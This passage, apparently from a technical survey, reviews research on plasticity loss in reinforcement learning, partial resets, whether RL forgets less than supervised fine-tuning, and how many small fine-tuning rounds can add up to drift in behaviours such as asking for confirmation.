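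**Falling feature rank.** The network computes its actions or values from features, which are the outputs of its last hidden layer. If two features always rise and fall together, they carry no more information than one. Effective rank measures how many independent directions the features use. It is exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), where p_i is the features' i-th singular value divided by the sum of all their singular values. Four equal shares give a rank of 4, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2.

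A similar loss can occur in the gradients. The neural tangent kernel is a table of the dot products between the gradients of the network's output for different inputs. Suppose the gradients for two states are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Changing the weights by (1, 0) then raises the output in the first state by 1 without affecting the second. If the second gradient becomes (0.9, 0.1), the same result requires a change of (1, −9), which is about nine times as large. A low-rank kernel means that the outputs for many inputs are similarly hard to change independently.

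**Weights tend to grow during long training.** The popular optimiser Adam takes steps of roughly the same size however large the weight is, so a step of 0.001 changes a weight of 0.1 by 1% but a weight of 10 by only 0.01%. Large weights in one layer also magnify the effect of changes in the layers before it. Some updates may therefore change the network's output too little and others too much.

The Adam optimiser can take oversized steps after a task changes. It divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With its usual settings, the first average covers about ten updates and the second about a thousand. A steady gradient of any size gives a step equal to the learning rate. Suppose the gradient has long been 0.001 because the agent has mastered its task, then jumps to 1 when the task changes. Ten updates later, the first average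 is 0.65 but the square root of the second is only 0.10, so the step is 6.5 times the learning rate. Resetting the optimiser when the task changes prevents this, but requires knowing when the change occurs.

**New data gets diluted.** When an agent trains on a growing store of past experience, each new episode makes up a smaller share of the data. After k episodes, the newest one makes up 1/k of the data, which is 1% after 100 episodes and 0.01% after 10,000. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified value-learning algorithm that the gradient from new data shrinks at the same rate, leaving aside changes in the learning targets. Its remedy is to sample recent experience more often. However, many agents keep only a fixed amount of recent experience, so the dilution stops once the store is full. PPO has no long-term store, so dilution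 can't explain its plasticity loss.

### What internal indicators predict

In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) tested whether an operator could tell from a checkpoint's units or rank how well it would learn the next task. They trained small networks on long sequences of supervised tasks and saved checkpoints during training. For each checkpoint, they measured the gain, which is the share of its loss on a held-out task that k further updates removed. If the loss fell from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, the gain was 0.25.

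They then took pairs of checkpoints and counted how often each indicator correctly picked the one that would gain more. These are the results for a single update:

| Indicator | Slowly changing regression | Digits with shuffled pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active units | 67% | 35% |
| Effective rank of features | 70% | 86% |
| Rank of tangent kernel | 77% | not measured |
| Optimization readiness | 99% | 91% |

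On the digits, the share of active units did worse than guessing, which would be right half the time. However, the scoring counts ties as errors, which penalises an indicator that gives many checkpoints the same value.

Optimization readiness is their own measure. It multiplies the strength of the gradient on the new task by its reliability:

readiness = (‖g‖²/L) × ‖g‖²/(‖g‖² + V)

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the average gradient, L is the loss and V is the variance of the gradient between batches. If ‖g‖² is 4, L is 2 and V is 12, readiness is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The drawback is that computing readiness requires labelled data from the new task. An operator who has such data could also train a copy of the checkpoint for a few hundred updates and check its performance.

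Wang and colleagues also prove that high rank does not guarantee learning. In one of their examples with 100 inputs, the features have an effective rank of 98, but gradient descent makes no progress because all the network's errors are on two inputs for which its features provide no gradient. Neither rank measure uses the task's labels, so neither can detect that the missing directions are the ones the task needs. The example is artificial, and the experiments did not involve agents, whose return may not rise when their loss falls.

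In *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out another problem with using the dormant-neuron ratio in modern networks. A unit's output can be a poor guide to whether it can still learn if the network merges several branches, normalises its layers or uses activation functions other than ReLU. A leaky ReLU unit, for instance, still receives a gradient when its input is negative. Their version of the ratio therefore uses the size of the gradient that reaches the unit instead of the unit's output. In an agent learning to make a simulated dog walk, a method based on outputs missed many units that received little gradient and reset others that were still learning.

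### How churn feeds on itself

Many agents train two networks side by side. A value network estimates the return from each action, and a policy network learns to choose actions with high estimates. Tang and Berseth showed how churn, the change an update causes in states outside its batch, can pass back and forth between them:

1. An update to the value network changes its estimates in other states (value churn).
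2. The policy then learns from the altered estimates, and its own updates change its actions in yet more states (policy churn).
3. The value network's learning targets depend on the actions that the policy would take next. When those actions change, so do the targets, and the next value update starts from them.

Suppose that in some state the action "left" is really worth 5.0 and "right" 5.2. An update on other states raises the estimate for "left" to 5.4, so the policy switches to it. States that lead to this one now get a target based on 5.4 instead of 5.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, their targets are 0.18 too high, even though no new experience supported the increase.

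To limit churn, Tang and Berseth add a penalty for changes on a separate batch of states. The policy then maximises

J − λ × (average distance between current and previous policy on the reference batch)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ideally the penalty would apply to the change that the coming update is about to make, but this isn't known in advance, so they use the change since the previous update instead.

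In PPO networks four times the usual width, the penalty raised the average final return from 3,014 to 4,917 for a simulated ant and from 2,998 to 4,831 for a simulated humanoid, over six runs each. For TD3 and SAC, limiting policy churn often helped, but limiting value churn helped only slightly.

These gains don't prove that the feedback loop caused the trouble. Tang and Berseth also tried the penalty on IQL, which lacks the complete loop because its value networks are trained without using the policy. The penalty still improved most scores, so churn may be harmful even without the loop.

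Tang and colleagues extended this work to agents that face a series of tasks. They argue that as tasks change, the rank of the tangent kernel falls and the gradients for different states become more alike. Each update then affects more states, so churn rises and makes learning less stable. Penalising churn pushes the dot products between different states' gradients towards zero, which helps to preserve the rank. The penalty also changes the effective step size, which may be another reason it works. Across 24 series of tasks, including simulated robots and simple video games, their method beat the alternatives in most cases. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* also targets the loss of rank and the similarity between gradients, but does so by giving each layer a fixed pathway beside the one that learns.

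Churn is not a simple gauge of plasticity, however, because a network that has stopped learning altogether has none.

### Full and partial resets

A more direct remedy is to reset the units that have stopped contributing. ReDo, a widely used method, finds dormant units at regular intervals, gives each one new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. Liu and colleagues' ReGraMa does the same for units with small gradients. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* proposes continual backpropagation, which replaces a small share of the least useful units at a time.

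Zeroing a reset unit's outgoing weights keeps its new random output from disturbing the layers above, but it also removes whatever the old unit contributed. A unit with an average output of only 0.05 and an outgoing weight of 10 adds 0.5 on average to a unit in the next layer, and a reset removes that all at once. When many units are reset together, the next layer suddenly gets unfamiliar inputs. The agent then acts differently and collects different data, and training on those data can make the policy still worse.

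*Calibrated Partial Resets* proposes moving every unit a small part of the way towards a fresh start instead. Its method, CPR, first gives each unit a utility u, the average size of the gradients on its incoming weights divided by the layer's average. At regular intervals it then calculates a reset fraction:

r = ρ × min(2σ(−κ(u − 1)), 1)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, ρ is the largest allowed value of the fraction r, and κ sets how sharply r falls for useful units. The new incoming weights are (1 − r) × old weights + r × random weights, and the outgoing weights are multiplied by 1 − r.

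With ρ = 0.015 and κ = 16, a unit of average or below-average utility moves 1.5% of the way at each reset. A unit with a utility of 1.1 moves 0.5%, and one with 1.3 moves only 0.02%. A unit that remained below average for 100 resets, and learned nothing in between, would keep 22% of its original incoming weights (0.985¹⁰⁰). The resets therefore replace most of such a unit's incoming weights, but slowly enough for the rest of the network to adjust.

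### A simulated ant on changing ground

McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah tested CPR by training an ant-like robot to run on ground whose friction changed every 20 million steps. They drew each friction value at random from between 0.02 and 2.0, so the ground could suddenly become up to 100 times as slippery. Each run lasted 400 million steps and covered 20 friction levels, and they ran each method with 15 random seeds. All the agents used PPO with Adam. One group had no added protection, and another used Shrink & Perturb, which shrinks all weights slightly and adds noise.

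The table shows average returns over the middle half of the runs. Return in this environment can't fall much below −2,000, so the last column gives the drop from peak to final return as a share of the distance from the peak to −2,000.

| Method | Peak return | Final return | Share of possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPR | 8,380 | 7,494 | 9% |
| Continual backpropagation | 7,495 | 5,643 | 20% |
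| ReGraMa | 6,804 | 4,635 | 25% |
| ReDo | 6,459 | 3,883 | 30% |
| Shrink & Perturb | 7,812 | −341 | 83% |
| Adam alone | 8,034 | −1,921 | 99% |

With Adam alone, the agent learned to run very well, but nearly all training runs ended close to the minimum score. The full-reset methods ended with far higher scores but never reached the same peaks. Hardly any Shrink & Perturb training runs ended near that method's final average, since some finished near 7,500 and others near −2,000.

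McCutcheon and colleagues define a policy collapse as a fall of at least 8,000 from an earlier peak that lasts at least 4 million steps. The time limit excludes brief drops just after the friction changes. By this definition, CPR was the only method with no collapses in any of its 15 runs. They also tried two other thresholds:

| Minimum fall | Methods with no collapses | Other results |
|---|---|---|
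| 4,000 | CPR | Adam and all three full-reset methods collapsed in more than 40% of runs |
| 8,000 | CPR | Every other method collapsed at least once |
| 10,000 | CPR, ReDo, ReGraMa | |

The three-way tie at the 10,000 threshold is misleading. An agent that peaks at 6,500 can only fall by about 8,500, so a typical ReDo or ReGraMa run could not have counted as a collapse. Yet at least a quarter of the runs with each method ended near the minimum. The 8,000 threshold also misses some failures, because about a quarter of the ReDo runs never got much above 2,000. The 4,000 threshold seems the most informative of the three, and CPR's lead is clearest there. A criterion based on each run's own peak, such as a fall of at least halfway from that peak to the minimum, would be fairer still.

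#### Did partial resets prevent the collapses?

The internal measurements fit the explanation that full resets are too abrupt. CPR's gradients fluctuated less than those of the full-reset methods, and its weights stayed smaller. With Adam alone, the dormant-neuron ratio climbed faster after 200 to 300 million steps, around when returns declined. But preventing dormancy was not enough to prevent collapse. Continual backpropagation also kept the ratio almost flat throughout, yet returns still fell by 4,000 or more in over 40% of its runs.

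The comparison also depends on the settings of the rival methods. The version of ReDo that performed best in tuning reset every unit with less than 65% of its layer's average output, as often as every 100 updates. Many of those units were probably still useful. The comparison therefore supports the view that full resets can be disruptive, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of resetting only dead units.

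Both parts of CPR seem necessary. When McCutcheon and colleagues lowered κ to 1 or less, so that useful and useless units moved by similar amounts, performance dropped sharply. With a very small ρ, performance declined gradually, and a large ρ lowered the peak, but any value from 0.01 to 0.05 prevented collapse in both the ant task and a similar humanoid task. The humanoid's final return was 4,611 with CPR and 4,001 with ReGraMa, but the ranges overlapped. On a sequence of three simple video games, CPR ended at 52 and the next-best method at 15, but there were only five runs each and the results varied widely.

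All these scores come from the task the agent was training on at the time, so they measure whether it could keep learning and performing, not whether it retained earlier tasks. Pulling weights towards random values might even speed up forgetting.

### How general is the problem?

McCutcheon and colleagues deliberately made the ant experiment harsh by having the agent collect relatively little experience before each set of updates, which makes the gradients noisier. They found that collecting more experience delayed the collapse of agents trained with Adam. On ten fixed robot-arm tasks lasting 2 million steps each, agents trained with Adam alone did about as well as the others.

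The learning algorithm also matters. *Forager* (Tang, Xiong et al., 2026) introduces a grid world in which an agent collects mushrooms and sees only its immediate surroundings. The mushrooms' values switch every 250,000 steps without warning. Over 30 runs, DQN got slightly worse with time and PPO got much worse. Both were still learning something, because their scores fell when the researchers stopped training halfway.

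DQN declined only mildly in the grid world, but *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports severe losses for the same algorithm, so the grid-world result does not show that DQN is generally safe. All the grid-world agents used layer normalisation, which earlier work found to protect plasticity, and their tasks were simpler than Atari games.

Penalising weights for moving away from their initial values prevented PPO's plasticity loss in this experiment. Juliani and Ash likewise found that "regenerative" methods worked consistently in on-policy training, while some remedies developed for other settings did worse than no remedy. But memory helped PPO more than any of these penalties. A recurrent version, which carries information from one step to the next, showed no plasticity loss and performed almost as well as a search program that could see the whole map. PPO may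 therefore have seemed unable to learn partly because it couldn't work out what was happening in the environment. The recurrent agent still needed training, since it also got worse when Tang, Xiong and colleagues froze it.

How suddenly the tasks change may matter just as much. Liu and Mou gave an image classifier a series of tasks, each with new random labels for the same handwritten digits. With abrupt changes, its training accuracy fell from 100% to chance within about 50 tasks. They then made each change gradual by blending the old labels into a uniform distribution over all the digits, and then that distribution into the new labels. Accuracy stayed close to perfect with 50 small steps per change and declined with two large ones, though less than with an abrupt change.

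One explanation comes from a proof about gradient descent. If the task changes slightly, the best weights also move slightly, and the current weights stay close enough for training to reach the new best ones. After a large change, the network may start in a region from which training leads to a poor solution. The proof assumes that each small change transforms the loss in a simple way, which real changes may not do.

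The uniform labels could also have helped by making the network unlearn its old answers before each new task, much like a mild reset. However, Liu and Mou got similar results with a small language model on a text task, where they only replaced old examples with new ones a few at a time. This makes it more likely that the gradual change itself was responsible.

The result comes from these classifiers and language models rather than from agents, but it suggests that tests with sudden changes exaggerate the risk for, say, a robot whose joints wear slowly. Abrupt tests are more realistic for the software agent, whose tools can change overnight. Its operator could still introduce the new examples gradually if the old ones remain available and the agent doesn't have to master the new tool immediately.

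## Does reinforcement learning forget less than supervised fine-tuning?

In most direct comparisons, reinforcement learning (RL) damages a model's earlier abilities less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does, even when both reach the same level on the new task. This doesn't make RL safe for repeated training, because it also causes a lot of forgetting on newer and harder tasks. Researchers disagree about why the two methods differ.

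### Comparing the methods at equal skill

A model that has learned little has usually forgotten little, so a fair comparison has to be between models that perform equally well on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues made this comparison by training dozens of models with each method, varying the learning rate and other settings. For each method they drew a Pareto frontier, which shows the best score on earlier abilities that any of the method's models achieved at each level of performance on the new task.

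They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. After each round they tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot policy with 7 billion parameters, to pick up a can in simulation, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. RL used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT examples were correct solutions written by other language models.

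As models improved on the new task, their scores on earlier abilities hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT. The drop was sharpest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with substantial losses. Larger models also showed this trade-off. SFT models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all lost earlier abilities as they approached high accuracy on the chemistry questions.

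A lower benchmark score can mean only that a model has started to format its answers differently. To check for deeper changes, Shenfeld and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with the original model's. On a scale where 1 means that the representations have the same structure, RL models scored 0.94 and SFT models with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. This supports the idea that SFT changes more of the network, but Palit and colleagues found that representations can change a lot without losing the knowledge in them.

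### KL as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a single quantity that would predict forgetting whichever method caused it. Forward KL on the new task was the best predictor, with an R² of 0.96 in the small digit network described earlier. Models from both methods lay close to the same quadratic curve. The fit was weaker in the language models (R² = 0.71), which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy.

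The digit task also allowed a direct test of the idea, because the network could label a 6 with any even number and still be correct. One set of SFT labels used 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. Another used 0 and 4 for even digits, and 1 and 5 for odd ones. The two sets gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but the same relationship between KL and forgetting.

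The researchers then calculated, for each image, which distribution over only correct labels was closest to the original network's output. SFT on labels drawn from these distributions caused less forgetting than RL did. In a further test, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off. Both results suggest that forgetting depends much more on the final policy than on the training algorithm.

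### Why on-policy training stays close to the old policy

Suppose two database queries would correctly answer a user's request, one nested and one using a join. Before a round of fine-tuning, the agent writes the nested query with probability 0.48, the join with probability 0.12 and a wrong query with probability 0.40. Many different policies would succeed every time, since the probability could be split between the two correct queries in any proportion.

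RL samples the agent's own queries and makes the correct ones more likely. If it scales up the two correct queries in proportion, their probabilities become 0.80 and 0.20, and the new policy has a reverse KL of 0.51 from the old one. If the SFT examples all use the join, SFT pulls the agent towards writing the join every time, which would give a reverse KL of ln(1/0.12) = 2.12. Both policies are always correct, but the second is about four times as far from the old one by this measure.

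Shenfeld and colleagues prove that proportional scaling gives the closest always-correct policy. For any policy q that is always correct,

KL(q‖old) = KL(q‖rescaled old) − ln p

where p is the old policy's chance of success. Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q is the rescaled old policy. In the example p = 0.6, so the smallest possible KL is −ln 0.6 = 0.51.

They also prove that repeated policy-gradient updates converge to the closest always-correct policy, but only for families of policies with a mathematical structure that neural networks generally lack. The proof concerns reverse KL, whereas forward KL predicted forgetting best. This mismatch is probably minor, since reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well in the small network (R² = 0.93).

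The formula also implies that RL has less of an advantage on tasks the agent can barely do. If the agent succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts, even the closest always-correct policy has a KL of 6.9.

### On-policy data or the reward signal?

RL differs from SFT in more than where its data come from. It also learns from wrong answers, which SFT never sees. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two differences by training on the chemistry questions with four methods:

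| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own current answers | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Answers from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |

The two methods in the top row kept earlier abilities much better than the two in the bottom row, so learning from wrong answers does not explain the difference.

Chen, Razin and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three tasks and measured the average loss on the others, along with mathematics and two safety tests. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

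| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

The first task's row overstates SFT's disadvantage, because SFT also learned more on that task. On the other two tasks, SFT learned less and still forgot far more. In a separate test of conversation, the model's win rate against GPT-4 was 41.6% before training, 42.0% after GRPO on arithmetic puzzles and 0.0% after SFT on the same puzzles. The fall to zero looks more like a change in how the model answers than a loss of everything it knew about conversation.

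When Chen and colleagues removed GRPO's KL penalty, forgetting stayed about the same, except in Llama models that learned to follow instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare each answer with others to the same prompt, usually forgot roughly as little as those trained with GRPO but learned less.

They also tested how recently the model must have generated its training data. A model fine-tuned on correct answers it had written before the round began forgot a lot. When it instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts, it forgot little or nothing and matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT on the new task. This is useful for operators because generating data once per pass takes less compute than generating it at every step.

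The KL explanation doesn't easily account for the failure with the older answers. Training on only the original model's correct answers should lead to the always-correct policy closest to that model, but the training evidently didn't reach it. On the instruction task, two small models had a KL of 52.4 and 25.0 after this kind of SFT, compared with 2.6 and 1.5 after GRPO. The models may have overfitted to a limited set of answers. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but then the model didn't learn the new task as well.

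#### The reward-signal explanation

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. On average, accuracy ended 10.4 points below its best level with SFT and 2.3 points below with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge, the original model scored 47.5%, the SFT model 30.6% and the GRPO model 48.3%.

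Removing the KL penalty barely changed the final accuracy on the seven tasks (59.5% compared with 60.0%), but training became unstable and the researchers had to restart it from earlier checkpoints several times. They attribute the low forgetting mainly to the missing gradients described earlier rather than to the penalty. GRPO doesn't update the network on prompts that the model has mastered or finds far too hard, while SFT pushes it towards the given answer every time.

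Skipping the hard prompts can't be enough to prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues trained models on their own earlier correct answers, which also excluded prompts that the original model never solved, and those models still forgot badly.

Leaving mastered prompts alone is largely a consequence of using on-policy data. If every answer earns the same reward, training pushes up the log-probability of each answer as often as the policy produces it, and these pushes cancel out on average:

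Σ π(a) ∇ln π(a) = ∇Σ π(a) = ∇1 = 0

The pushes cancel only if the answers come from the current policy. Otherwise, they generally add up to a net change. The two explanations therefore overlap, and on-policy data seems the more basic one. Lai and colleagues call their account empirically motivated and say that nobody has yet measured the interference between tasks directly.

### Robot policies

Vision-language-action models are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Most start from a large vision-language model and then train on recordings of many robots. Two 2026 papers trained such models on sequences of tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm, and got very different results without any stored data from earlier tasks. The table shows the average fall in success on earlier tasks, in percentage points:

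| Task set | RL | Imitation, Pi0 | Imitation, GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling different objects | 1.0 | 70 | 75 |
| Longer jobs | −2.4 | 56 | 76 |

The RL results come from Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*. They used GRPO with LoRA, a method that freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, B might have 8 columns and A 8 rows, so training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. After the whole sequence, the robot was also 3 to 6 points better at tasks it had never practised. Training on all the tasks at once gave a success rate 0.7 to 4.6 points higher.

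The imitation results come from *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), but the claim in its title holds only for training with replay. The models in the table learned to copy demonstrations of one task after another without replay, which is a form of SFT. Mixing in a stored sample of earlier demonstrations, equal to 20% of each task's data, reduced the falls to between −7 and 8 points, where a negative fall is a gain. With only 2%, pretrained models typically lost 10 to 20 points, and small policies trained from scratch lost 40 to 50.

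The researchers also trained Pi0's architecture from scratch with 20% replay. This version forgot as little as the pretrained one but succeeded in 66% of attempts, compared with 86% for the pretrained one. With enough replay, the main benefit of pretraining was better performance. Pretraining reduced forgetting more clearly when there was little stored data. Even when the models seemed to have forgotten a task, a few steps of fine-tuning restored their performance, which means much of the underlying skill had survived.

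The difference in the table should not be credited entirely to RL. The two papers used different models, and Hu and colleagues' robot already succeeded in 56% to 83% of attempts before the sequence began, so it had less to learn. Hu and colleagues also report that removing the large pretrained model, LoRA or on-policy RL makes forgetting significantly worse. RL alone evidently did not prevent forgetting in Wołczyk and colleagues' small robot-arm policy, which forgot two of its four skills while practising the others.

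### Recent tasks on which RL forgets

Luo and colleagues argue that earlier studies made RL look better than it is because their tasks were too old or too narrow. For example, Lai and colleagues used datasets that came out two to seven years before the model they fine-tuned, so the model's earlier training may have included similar material.

Luo and colleagues therefore built a benchmark called MRCL from five datasets released between May and October 2025. The tasks, in order, are answering questions about medical images, finding a path across a grid, solving mathematics problems with diagrams, reassembling a cut-up picture and interpreting financial charts. They chose tasks on which the original model did poorly and gave the reference answers a low probability.

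They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the five tasks in sequence. The table compares its average accuracy on each task right after training on it with its average on all five at the end:

| Method | Just trained | Final | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |

RL clearly forgot, but less than SFT did. The same was true of models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. Across the three sizes, GRPO and GSPO lost 48% to 69% as much as SFT. The paper's title, *RL Forgets!*, is therefore compatible with the claim that RL forgets less.

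The datasets contain answers but no worked reasoning, so the SFT models learned to answer immediately, while the RL models reasoned step by step before answering. This difference in format could account for part of the gap.

The grid task accounted for more than half of the fall with each of SFT, GRPO and GSPO. With GRPO, accuracy on it fell from 46.1% to 15.3%, which is below the 20.8% that the original model scored with the same kind of prompt. A single wrong move on this task makes the whole path wrong. Average accuracy on the other four tasks also fell, by 11.3 points with SFT, 5.9 with GRPO and 7.0 with GSPO.

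Luo and colleagues propose CPO as a remedy for forgetting in RL. Other researchers also treat this forgetting as a problem. For example, *CFA* (2026) tries to reduce it with "content-free anchors".

### Can KL on the new task stand in for KL on old tasks?

Shenfeld and colleagues predict forgetting from KL on the new task. Luo and colleagues accept KL on the new task as a substitute for KL on old tasks only when the tasks are similar.

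As evidence, they say that GRPO's KL penalty, which applies to the new task, fails to reduce forgetting. But in their own results, the penalty cut the 4-billion-parameter model's fall from 10.9 to 6.5 points and raised its final accuracy. It also cut the 2-billion-parameter model's fall from 11.6 to 6.5 points, but that model learned so much less that its final accuracy was lower. The penalty seems to reduce forgetting but also limit learning somewhat. In any case, Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models without a penalty, and they claim that KL predicts forgetting.

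Chen and colleagues' results are a better test of that claim. The correlation of 0.52 mentioned earlier covers two small models, three training methods and three new tasks. Squaring it gives an R² of 0.27, the share of the variation that a straight line explains. This isn't directly comparable with the R² of 0.71 from Shenfeld and colleagues, because they fitted a curve.

Much of the weakness comes from pooling different tasks. SFT on arithmetic puzzles gave KL values of about 800 to 1,250, while SFT on general knowledge gave values of 3 to 48 and sometimes caused even more forgetting. Within each task, the published figures give much higher correlations:

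| New task | Correlation between KL and forgetting |
|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.75 |
| General knowledge | 0.90 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 0.90 |

Each of these is based on only six models, and they mainly reflect the large gap between GRPO and SFT. KL was a poor predictor of which kind of SFT would forget more. In four of six comparisons between SFT on another model's answers and SFT on the model's own earlier answers, the version with the larger KL forgot less.

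KL on the new task therefore looks useful for comparing candidate checkpoints from the same round, especially when they come from different training methods. But the same KL value can correspond to very different amounts of forgetting in different rounds, so the software agent's operator shouldn't apply one KL limit to both database queries and software releases.

To settle the dispute, researchers could train many copies of one model, some with SFT and others with RL, on several new tasks that vary in how close they are to the earlier ones. For each copy, they would measure KL on the new task and both KL and loss on the old tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues would be right if a single curve predicted old-task loss from new-task KL equally well for close and distant tasks. Luo and colleagues would be right if those predictions got worse with distance but predictions from old-task KL did not.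 The existing experiments leave this open. For example, Luo and colleagues measured KL on old tasks but used it only to compare GSPO with CPO.

### Do familiar benchmarks hide forgetting?

A model that already does well on a task before training has little new skill to lose, so even a small drop in its score can erase much of what it gained. In the experiment by Lai and colleagues, the original model scored 90.5% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. GRPO raised this to 95.6%, but the score later fell to 93.0%, which erased about half of the gain.

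Dividing the average loss by the average gain over the original model makes the two benchmarks easier to compare. For Lai and colleagues the gain runs to each task's best score, and for Luo and colleagues to the score right after training:

| Benchmark and method | Gain | Loss | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, SFT | 14.9 | 10.4 | 70% |
| Lai and colleagues, GRPO | 12.8 | 2.3 | 18% |
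| Luo and colleagues, SFT | 28.0 | 22.5 | 80% |
| Luo and colleagues, GRPO | 24.9 | 10.9 | 44% |
| Luo and colleagues, GSPO | 35.6 | 14.1 | 40% |

Most of the difference between the benchmarks disappears for SFT but not for RL, where it shrinks but the share lost is still more than twice as high on the newer tasks. So the smaller gains explain only part of the difference.

Luo and colleagues explain the rest by arguing that the model had probably already been trained on the older material. They show that a 4-billion-parameter model assigns lower probability, on average, to the reference answers in MRCL than to those in the older datasets. This is weak evidence of familiarity, because a model can assign low probability to the answer to a hard question even if it has been trained on many similar questions. The model they tested is also not the one that Lai and colleagues trained.

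Forgetting can also show up on old benchmarks. Both teams tested their models on POPE, a 2023 test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in a picture. The score rose from 86.6 to 88.5 after GRPO on the older tasks, but fell from 87.2 to 83.7 after GRPO on MRCL. If familiarity with the test were enough to protect a score, the second score should not have fallen. The training tasks may matter more than the age of the test.

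This would fit a simulation by Chen and colleagues that models a policy as a mixture of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. RL moved the second curve to its target and left the first largely intact, while SFT took probability away from the first. But when the researchers placed the target farther away, RL began to cause forgetting too.

The RL learning rates also differed. Luo and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the rate Lai and colleagues used, and larger steps can cause more interference. But a high rate doesn't always cause forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found little forgetting at rates of 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ in single rounds of training on a smaller model.

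A decisive experiment would vary only familiarity. Researchers could take a model whose original training data are public, choose a benchmark that appears in those data and write new questions of the same type and difficulty. They would train one copy on the benchmark and another on the new questions, with identical settings, and then train both on the same later tasks. If the copy trained on the new questions lost a larger share of its gain, that would indicate that familiarity hides forgetting. If both lost about the same share, the likelier explanation would be that RL causes more forgetting when a task requires a larger change in the policy.

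## Can many small updates add up to a large change in behaviour?

Many small updates can add up to a large change if they tend to push the policy in the same direction. An operator who compares each checkpoint only with the one before it can miss the cumulative change, because every comparison shows a small difference. Safety behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests, are especially vulnerable because task rewards usually don't measure them.

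### How drift accumulates

Suppose that each round moves the policy by a KL of 0.001. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use a fuller version of the earlier Fisher approximation, which includes interactions between weights:

KL ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

Here Δθ is the vector of weight changes and F is the Fisher information matrix, so the KL still grows with the square of the change.

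After N rounds, Δθ is the sum of N steps. Multiplying out the formula gives one term for each round and N(N − 1) cross terms for pairs of rounds. If each round has a KL of κ and the average correlation between the steps of two rounds is c, then

total KL ≈ κ × [N + N(N − 1)c]

With κ = 0.001, the totals are:

| Correlation between rounds | After 20 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated directions) | 0.02 | 0.1 |
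| 0.1 | 0.058 | 1.1 |
| 1 (same direction) | 0.4 | 10 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 almost triples the total after 20 rounds. If later rounds undo earlier ones, the correlation is negative and the total can be close to zero.

Suppose the software agent asks for confirmation before deleting a file 90% of the time. A round of fine-tuning that lowers this to 88.6% has a KL of about 0.001 in that state. If 20 rounds each lower the rate by the same KL, the agent ends up asking about 52% of the time. If each round instead raises or lowers the rate at random by that KL, the rate typically ends between 83% and 95%.

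The formula assumes that each step is small and that F stays constant throughout. In the confirmation example F changes a little, so the exact KL between the first and last policies is 0.34 instead of 0.4. The error could be much bigger in a large network, so the largest totals in the table are rough. Springer and colleagues stress that F changes during training, so a direction in which the weights could once move harmlessly may become sensitive.

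A cruder bound holds without either assumption. A KL divergence of 0.001 implies a total variation distance of at most 0.022, by Pinsker's inequality. The distance between the first and last policies can't exceed the sum of the distances between successive ones, so after 20 rounds it is at most 0.45, provided that every comparison uses the same states. After 45 rounds the bound exceeds 1, which is the largest possible total variation distance, so it no longer limits how much the policy could have changed.

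### Fixed and moving reference policies

A limit on the KL from the previous checkpoint therefore doesn't bound total drift, because that checkpoint changes every round. Developers can bound drift over any number of rounds by limiting the KL from a fixed reference policy instead. If the software agent must stay within a KL of 0.02 from its original policy and keeps moving in one direction, it will reach the limit in its fifth round.

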